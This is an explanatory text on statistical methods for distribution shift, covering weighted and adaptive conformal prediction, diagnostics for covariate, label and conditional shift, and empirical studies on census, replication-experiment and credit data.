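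When the weights are known, one can also look for the shortest valid intervals. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proved that ranking candidate labels by their conditional density gives the lowest expected length among methods with the same general guarantee. The density is unknown in practice. In tests with strong shifts, a version that selects among estimated densities usually gave shorter intervals than other weighted methods, though coverage sometimes differed.

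Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed that the same approach works under label shift. The weights then depend on the label, so the method must test each candidate label with its own weight. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates trace both versions to weighted exchangeability in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

### Relying on recent errors

Under gradual change, P(Y|X) may drift too, so importance weights based on the inputs are not enough. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead give each past error a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and place a weight of 1 at infinity for the new example. For independent data, they proved that

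coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ_i w̃_i · TV(P_i, P_{n+1}), where w̃_i = w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j).

The proof is based on swapping the new example with a past one, chosen at random according to the weights. If the swap did not change the distribution of the data, coverage would be at least 1 − α. Otherwise, coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the average total variation distance between the distributions of the data before and after the swap. The factor of 2 appears because the swap moves two examples.

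Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step and the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 per step into the past. The weighted average age of the data is then at most 99 steps, and the loss of coverage is at most

2 · 0.0001 · 99 ≈ 0.02.

A 90% interval therefore has at least 88% coverage. If all errors from the last 1,000 steps had equal weight, the bound would guarantee only 80%.

The drawback is a smaller effective sample size, which levels off at (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) as the history grows, where ρ is the shrinkage factor. The next table shows the trade-off for a target coverage of 90%. Its last column gives the approximate standard deviation of coverage between samples when there is no drift.

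| Factor per step | Maximum loss from drift (points) | Effective sample size | Variation between samples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 39 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 199 | 2.1 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 1,999 | 0.7 |

With a factor of 0.9 or less, the weight at infinity always exceeds 10%, so every 90% interval is infinite.

If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage, but incorrect importance weights can. A sharper form of the bound compares the distributions of the model's errors instead of the data, so drift in inputs that the model ignores does not loosen it. But the bound guarantees little after an abrupt change. If the weights decay by a factor of 0.99 per step, the possible loss of coverage is still 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

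Barber and colleagues tested the method on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power flowed between two states. They used a version of conformal prediction that retrains the model instead of holding out data. As a control, they shuffled the data to make the observations exchangeable.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Coverage on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
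| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| More weight on recent errors | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| More weight on recent data in the model too | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

Weighting the errors restored most of the lost coverage but made the intervals wider. Training the model mainly on recent data made it more accurate, so the intervals became narrower than the original ones.

Models trained on many other time series can leave more of the data for calibration. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) found that these models gave more reliable conformal intervals than traditional methods when data were scarce. The models' built-in intervals lack the coverage guarantee of conformal intervals. *RareCP* (2026) reports that the built-in 80% intervals of eight such models covered between 71% and 85% of the values in one electricity dataset.

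### Correcting after each mistake

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no assumption about how the distribution changes. It adjusts the nominal error rate α_t of the next interval according to whether the last one missed:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the interval missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 90% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next interval wider. A success raises α_t by 0.0005. After 23 misses in a row from a starting value of 0.1, α_t falls below zero. The next interval is then infinite and cannot miss.

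This mechanism keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t records the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, that difference cannot grow without limit. After T steps, the average coverage is within

(0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 181/T

of 90%, whatever the data. This is 18 percentage points for T = 1,000 and 1.8 points for T = 10,000.

Average coverage is a poor guide to coverage at any given moment. A method that gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has 90% coverage but provides no information. More realistically, a hospital's intervals might cover 97% of cases on ordinary days and 27% during an epidemic. If the epidemic lasts for a tenth of the period, average coverage is again 90%.

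The next table compares the guarantees for a target of 90% and 1,000 past examples. The data are independent and drift by at most 0.0001 per step.

| Method | Data needed from the new distribution | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | At least 80% at the next step |
| Importance weights | Unlabelled inputs | At least 90% at the next step if P(Y\|X) is stable and the weights are correct |
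| Weights shrinking by 0.99 per step | Recent labels | At least 88% at the next step |
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.005 | The label after every prediction | At least 72% on average over the next 1,000 steps, even without a limit on drift |

Gibbs and Candès had to assume gradual change to bound the coverage error at a single time step. If the value of α_t that would give exactly 90% coverage moves by 0.0001 per step on average, their bound allows a root-mean-square error of about 12 percentage points at a given step, even with the best step size and otherwise ideal conditions. The result also assumes that the size of the shift is known, that the data follow a hidden Markov model, and that the prediction model is never refitted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), obtains a similar bound on local coverage without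 these three assumptions.

Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, while intervals with a fixed nominal error rate failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But coverage can be poor for a month even when the two-year average is good. The adaptive method's coverage also varied much more when they used absolute errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility.

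### The price of strict long-run coverage

Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size keeps changing its intervals even when the distribution is stable. Gui and colleagues asked how much of this instability is unavoidable. They required the average coverage over T steps to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target for every possible sequence of data. A method can meet this requirement and still achieve the same order of accuracy as ordinary conformal prediction on stable data when β is at most 1/2, but not when it is larger.

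The limit comes from chance, since even perfect 90% intervals rarely miss exactly 1,000 times in 10,000 steps. The number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. To match the target much more closely than that, a learner must deliberately make some intervals too wide or too narrow.

Gui and colleagues' method uses ordinary conformal intervals until the next outcome could break the limit. It then includes every possible label if a miss would break the limit, or no labels if a success would. For β = 1/2 and stable data, the coverage errors at each step sum to order √T. When adaptive conformal inference uses step sizes that shrink to give the same long-run guarantee, the sum is of order T^(3/4). For T = 10,000 and constants set to 1, the average error per step is 1 percentage point for Gui and colleagues' method and 10 points for adaptive conformal inference. Simulations with up to 250,000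 steps were consistent with these rates.

These accuracy results cover only stable data. For drifting data, Gui and colleagues point to Liang and colleagues (2026), who detect drift and recalibrate the intervals to keep coverage at each step close to the target. That method assumes independent data with limited total drift or a number of abrupt changes, and it does not guarantee long-run coverage for every sequence. How to achieve both kinds of coverage under drift remains an open question.

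## Can the assumptions be checked, and do they hold in real data?

The assumptions can be checked only in part. Without labels from the target, data cannot confirm that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, and past data cannot confirm that the next change will be small. A sample of target labels allows formal tests of whether P(Y|X) has changed, at least for inputs that also occur in the source. In US census data, changes in P(Y|X) appear to be the main reason models trained in one state lose accuracy in another. In a large collection of repeated social science experiments, methods that assume covariate shift were overconfident, but the observed differences between participants gave a useful limit on the changes in P(Y|X) those methods ignore.

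### What unlabelled data can show

The covariate shift assumption allows P(X) to change in any way, so no set of unlabelled inputs can contradict it. A learner can check whether the source covers the target and whether the importance weights are small enough to use, but neither check detects a change in P(Y|X). After such a change, the model can become less accurate while its inputs, predictions and stated confidence all look normal. A safety check that relies on a trained model can fail in the same way. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, mention a sepsis prediction model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse in practice than its vendor claimed. Finding such a gap requires labels, in this case records of which patients developed sepsis.

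Label shift can be tested against the inputs, whose distribution must be a mixture of the source's class distributions. The clinic's test is positive for 80% of ill and 10% of healthy patients, so the share of positives must lie between 10% and 80%. If only 5% of a large sample tested positive, label shift could not be the whole explanation.

More detailed inputs allow a stricter check. Suppose again that 60% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones test strongly positive. The new strain lowers the test's sensitivity to 60%, and suppose it also halves the share of ill patients who test strongly positive. When 30% of patients are ill, the clinic again estimates a prevalence of 21%. At that prevalence, about 136 of 1,000 patients should test strongly positive, but only about 97 do. The difference is more than four standard errors, so the clinic can reject label shift without any new diagnoses.

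However, unlabelled data can refute label shift but cannot confirm it, because other changes can look identical in such data. If the new strain made two in seven ill patients produce the same results as healthy ones, the sensitivity would again be 60%, but the results would perfectly fit label shift with a prevalence of 21%.

A limit on drift can be checked against past labelled data. Suppose a hospital has measured 24 monthly changes, all below 0.02. If the next change is exchangeable with these, it has a 1/25, or 4%, chance of being the largest so far. Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument and has the same weakness, since past data cannot confirm that future changes will be exchangeable with past ones. The argument also doesn't limit how large the next change could be if it is the largest.

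### Tests that use target labels

With some labels from the target, one can test each part of the distribution separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, propose a method called DetectShift for this purpose. It measures every change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over target examples of the logarithm of target probability divided by source probability. This measure splits exactly in two ways:

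KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

For the clinic's rise in prevalence from 10% to 30%, the values are as follows.

| Split | Change in the marginal distribution | Change in the conditional distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) and P(Y\|X) | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.154 |
| P(Y) and P(X\|Y) | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |

The zero in the second row identifies label shift. Under covariate shift, the zero would be in the first row.

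To estimate these numbers, DetectShift pools labelled examples from both distributions and trains three classifiers to predict which distribution each example came from. One uses both the input and the label, one uses only the input, and one uses only the label. Their predicted probabilities are converted to density ratios, as for importance weights. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over held-out target examples gives estimates of KL(X,Y), KL(X) and KL(Y). Subtracting KL(X) or KL(Y) from KL(X,Y) then gives the corresponding conditional term.

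The estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the method also checks how large they would be by chance. For P(X), P(Y) and the joint distribution, it randomly reassigns the tags "source" and "target" many times and recomputes the estimate each time. For P(X|Y), it shuffles the tags within each class, which preserves any difference in class frequencies. These tests raise false alarms no more often than the chosen rate, such as 5%.

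For P(Y|X), shuffling would require many examples with the same input. DetectShift therefore estimates P(Y|X) from the pooled training data and replaces the target labels with random draws from this estimate. A poor estimate can cause false alarms. If it gives every example a probability of 0.52 when the true probability is 0.50, the guarantee only limits the false alarm rate to about 10% with 10 test labels and about 52% with 1,000. The actual rate may be lower, but the guarantee is weakest when testing whether P(Y|X) is stable, which is the most important assumption under covariate shift.

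Maia Polo and colleagues tried DetectShift on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source contained only MNIST images, and the share of USPS images in the target rose to 50%. DetectShift found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but none in P(Y|X), and importance weighting improved a classifier's accuracy on the mixed data. Each comparison had only about 310 test images, so the failure to detect a change in P(Y|X) is weak evidence on its own that P(Y|X) was stable, but the improvement from weighting supports that conclusion.

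They also created label shifts in two image datasets and a set of product reviews. Unless the shift was very small, DetectShift detected the changes in P(Y), P(X) and P(Y|X) and correctly detected none in P(X|Y). The alternative tests they tried missed the change in P(Y|X).

### Inputs that the source lacks

DetectShift assumes that every target input could also occur in the source. Without this assumption, comparing P(Y|X) between source and target is meaningless, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains. If the source contains no patients over 80, its data are consistent with any probability of illness at age 85. One statistician could set this probability to 0 and another to 1, and they would report different conditional shifts for the same two populations.

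Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They match source and target inputs by optimal transport, with an extra entropy term that makes the best matching unique. Their measure of covariate shift is the cost of this matching. Their measure of conditional shift is the average distance between the label distributions at matched inputs. If the loss and the predictor h change only gradually as their arguments change, then

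target risk ≤ source risk + A · (covariate shift) + B · (conditional shift),

where A and B depend on how fast the loss and the predictor can change. Unlike λ in the earlier bound for domain adaptation, every term can be estimated from labelled samples.

When inputs are high-dimensional, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart, so the estimated distance between source and target needs a correction. Chen and Xia split each sample in half and use the distance between the halves to make this correction. In simulations with 70 inputs, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the usual one was far too high.

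Noisy labels bias the estimate of conditional shift upward. If every label is a fair coin toss in both populations, two matched examples have different labels half the time, so the estimated shift is 0.5 although nothing has changed. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is limited by the unavoidable prediction error in the two populations, so it is small only when the inputs determine the labels almost completely.

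Even the true value of their measure can be positive under covariate shift. Suppose that y = x everywhere, and that the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. However we match source inputs to target inputs, the matched inputs differ by 1 on average. Their labels therefore also differ by 1 on average, and the measure of conditional shift equals 1. The bound on the target risk remains correct, but a large value of the measure does not show that the rule relating inputs to labels has changed.

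This matters for Chen and Xia's main practical example, a public contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes from families absent from the training data. Thousands of participants had struggled. Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 enzyme families and found that their bound was usually slightly above the actual error on 120 others. They attribute the contest's difficulty to a large conditional shift, but some of the measured shift could come from noisy measurements or from the distance between matched enzymes. They also trained on the 60 families with the lowest initial error, which made the others look harder.

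### Attributing lost accuracy

A change in the distribution matters to a user mainly if it makes predictions worse. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the loss of accuracy itself between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). They compare the model's errors over a hypothetical *shared distribution* of inputs, with density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both source and target have many examples.

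Suppose, as before, that 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are old. Old patients then make up 21% of the shared distribution. A classifier misclassifies 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients in the source, and 8% and 30% in the target.

| Step | Error before | Error after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From source to shared inputs, with source labels | 6.5% | 8.1% | 1.6 |
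| From source to target labels, on shared inputs | 8.1% | 12.5% | 4.4 |
| From shared to target inputs, with target labels | 12.5% | 19.0% | 6.5 |

The remedy depends on which step is large. If the first is large, the source already contains the difficult cases, and reweighting may be enough. If the second is large, the user may need new labels or an additional input. If the third is large, collecting examples of inputs that were rare in the source may help.

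The division depends on the choice of shared distribution. In the example, the change in P(Y|X) adds 3.7 points to the error when measured on the source's inputs and 6.5 points when measured on the target's. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions are possible, and report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

The method also measures how a shift affects one model's error, not how much the distribution has changed. When prevalence in the clinic rises from 10% to 30%, the error of the rule that follows the test rises from 11% to 13%. The change in P(Y|X) lowers the error by 2 points, because positive results have become more trustworthy, and the changes in P(X) raise it by 4. A user who relied on these numbers could wrongly conclude that P(Y|X) needs no attention.

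Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to P(Y|X). When education was included as an input, accuracy in Maryland was 70%. This shows that the diagnosis can lead to a remedy, but not how common such shifts are, because the researchers created this one by leaving out education.

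In two other tests, the training data was skewed towards people aged 25 or younger. When the data contained nobody older, the method attributed the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were underrepresented, more of the loss came from the first step, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

They also examined land-use classification in satellite images, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 or later. The mix of regions also differed. For an ordinary neural network, most of the loss in accuracy came from a change in the distribution of its features. A network trained to align source and target features lost less accuracy from this change but much more from a change in P(Y|features), and it did no better overall. Johansson and colleagues had predicted this kind of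 failure for domain-invariant features.

### Differences between US states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, applied this decomposition to 7,650 pairs of training and test locations, compared with 169 pairs in an earlier benchmark, WhyShift. They used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has moved in the past year, or has public health insurance. For each of these three tasks, they trained models on data from each of 51 states or equivalent areas and tested them in every other one.

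They conclude that these shifts are mainly changes in P(Y|X), probably because the data lack variables that matter, as in the example of age and smoking. But the supporting plots show only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest losses from P(Y|X), and this selection favours that conclusion. The pairs also overlap heavily, because they all come from one survey of the same 51 areas.

In computer vision, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues expect changes in P(X) to dominate, because people label images consistently wherever the images come from. The digit experiment fits this view, but the changing hairstyles in the yearbook portraits showed that it need not hold for every visual task.

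A few target labels helped in the census tasks, especially where P(Y|X) had changed most. Zeng and colleagues turned each person's record into text, used a language model to convert the text into numerical features, and trained a small neural network on them. In the insurance task, further training on 32 target labels raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 5.4 points for the 500 pairs with the largest shifts in P(Y|X), compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs.

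The method used 64 target labels in total, because it needed another 32 to choose the training settings. When Zeng and colleagues instead used all 64 to choose the settings, the result was almost as good on the income task but clearly worse on the other two.

### The same experiments at 65 sites

Missing variables could be less of a problem in controlled experiments, where researchers try to keep everything the same. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Most studies compare a treated group with a control group.

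For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues used every site in turn as the source and every other site as the target. They predicted the effect measured at the target site, with a 95% prediction interval, using full data from the source but only the participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's result too rarely, and so did intervals that assumed covariate shift and adjusted for the participants' characteristics with either of two standard methods. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse than the unadjusted ones because they underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the predicted effect closer to the measured one. The problem appeared even in the project whose organisers had invited laboratories with participants for whom they expected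 the original finding to hold.

The characteristics were still useful in another way. Jin and colleagues measured covariate shift by dividing the difference in each characteristic's average by its standard deviation and combining the results:

covariate shift = √( average over characteristics of (difference in means)² / variance ).

The measure of conditional shift was the difference in effects that remained after adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the individual variation that the characteristics do not explain. On this scale, conditional shift was usually smaller than covariate shift. Both tended to be larger between a US site and a foreign one than between two US sites.

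Adjusting for covariates can fail even when the conditional shift is smaller than the covariate shift in standardised units. Suppose the average age differs by 3 years, with a standard deviation of 10, and the share of women differs by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 50. The covariate shift is then √((0.3² + 0.2²)/2) = 0.25. Suppose also that the variation explained by these characteristics has a standard deviation of 2 points on the outcome scale, and the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 20. The covariate shift of 0.25 then changes the effect by about 0.5 points, while a conditional shift of only 0.1 changes it by 2 points, four times as much.

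Jin and colleagues therefore construct the interval

adjusted effect ± (covariate shift) · (standard deviation of the unexplained variation),

which is the adjusted effect plus or minus 5 points in the example. For most hypotheses, these intervals reached the intended 95% coverage. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift also did so, but they were much wider. When results for other hypotheses at the same sites were available, Jin and colleagues used them to set the ratio between the two shifts. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as short as if the true ratios had been known.

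To explain the pattern, they propose a model in which many small, independent influences change the distribution. Each makes some kinds of participant slightly more or less common, whether or not the researchers recorded the relevant characteristic. The influences don't act more strongly on any particular characteristic, so recorded and unrecorded characteristics shift by similar amounts in standardised units. Part of the unexplained variation comes from the random assignment to treatment, which the experimenters control and which does not shift, so the conditional shift is smaller on average.

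Under the model, the conditional shift can exceed the covariate shift, and would do so about a third of the time if random assignment played no part and there were many independent characteristics. For other confidence levels, Jin and colleagues suggest setting the limit on the conditional shift by multiplying the normal distribution's quantile by a constant such as 0.75. At 95%, the limit would be about 1.5 times the covariate shift, which is more cautious than the factor of 1 in their main test.

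Chance differences also contribute to both measures. With 100 participants at each site, a typical standardised difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14 even if the two populations are identical. Some of the agreement between the measures may therefore come from small samples rather than from similar shifts in the populations.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, where researchers try to repeat a study exactly and deviate only by accident. The random model may not apply to deliberate changes, because they favour one direction. Their example is one study that recruits university students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. Their results also concern average effects in experiments. A model that makes individual predictions could have large errors for some groups even if the average hardly changes.

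### Slow change and sudden breaks

Maia Polo and colleagues also studied credit records from Brazil, using 20,000 randomly chosen records per month from August 2019 to May 2020. The task was to predict whether a person would be 30 days late with a payment within the next three months, based on past payments, active contracts and amounts of money.

The shifts in P(X) and P(X|Y) grew from the beginning, as expected under gradual change. From February 2020, the gap between the total shift and each of these widened. By the decomposition above, P(Y|X) and P(Y) had therefore also changed more. The labels for February cover the following three months, when the pandemic reached Brazil's economy. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that relief measures, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates, changed who paid late.

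No single assumption fits this record. Covariate shift described the data poorly once P(Y|X) had changed, and a drift rate estimated from autumn 2019 data would have been a poor guide to spring 2020. A lender who monitored only the inputs would have missed part of the break. The labels would have revealed it, but each took three months to arrive.

Some breaks come from changes in record keeping. Suppose a hospital replaces its diagnosis codes overnight, and a model uses these codes as inputs. The patients have not changed, but many of the new codes never occur in the training data, so there is no overlap and importance weighting cannot help. A table that translates new codes into old ones may solve the problem without retraining. Unlike a change in P(Y|X), this break is visible immediately in the unlabelled inputs.

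Two evaluations a year apart cannot distinguish a sudden drop in accuracy from a gradual decline. Suppose the accuracy of a hospital's model falls from 90% to 84% over a year, and the hospital checks 1,000 labels a month. Each monthly accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 6-point drop in one month would be obvious. A steady decline of about half a point a month would be too small to detect between neighbouring months, but a line fitted to all twelve values would estimate the slope to within about 0.1 points a month.
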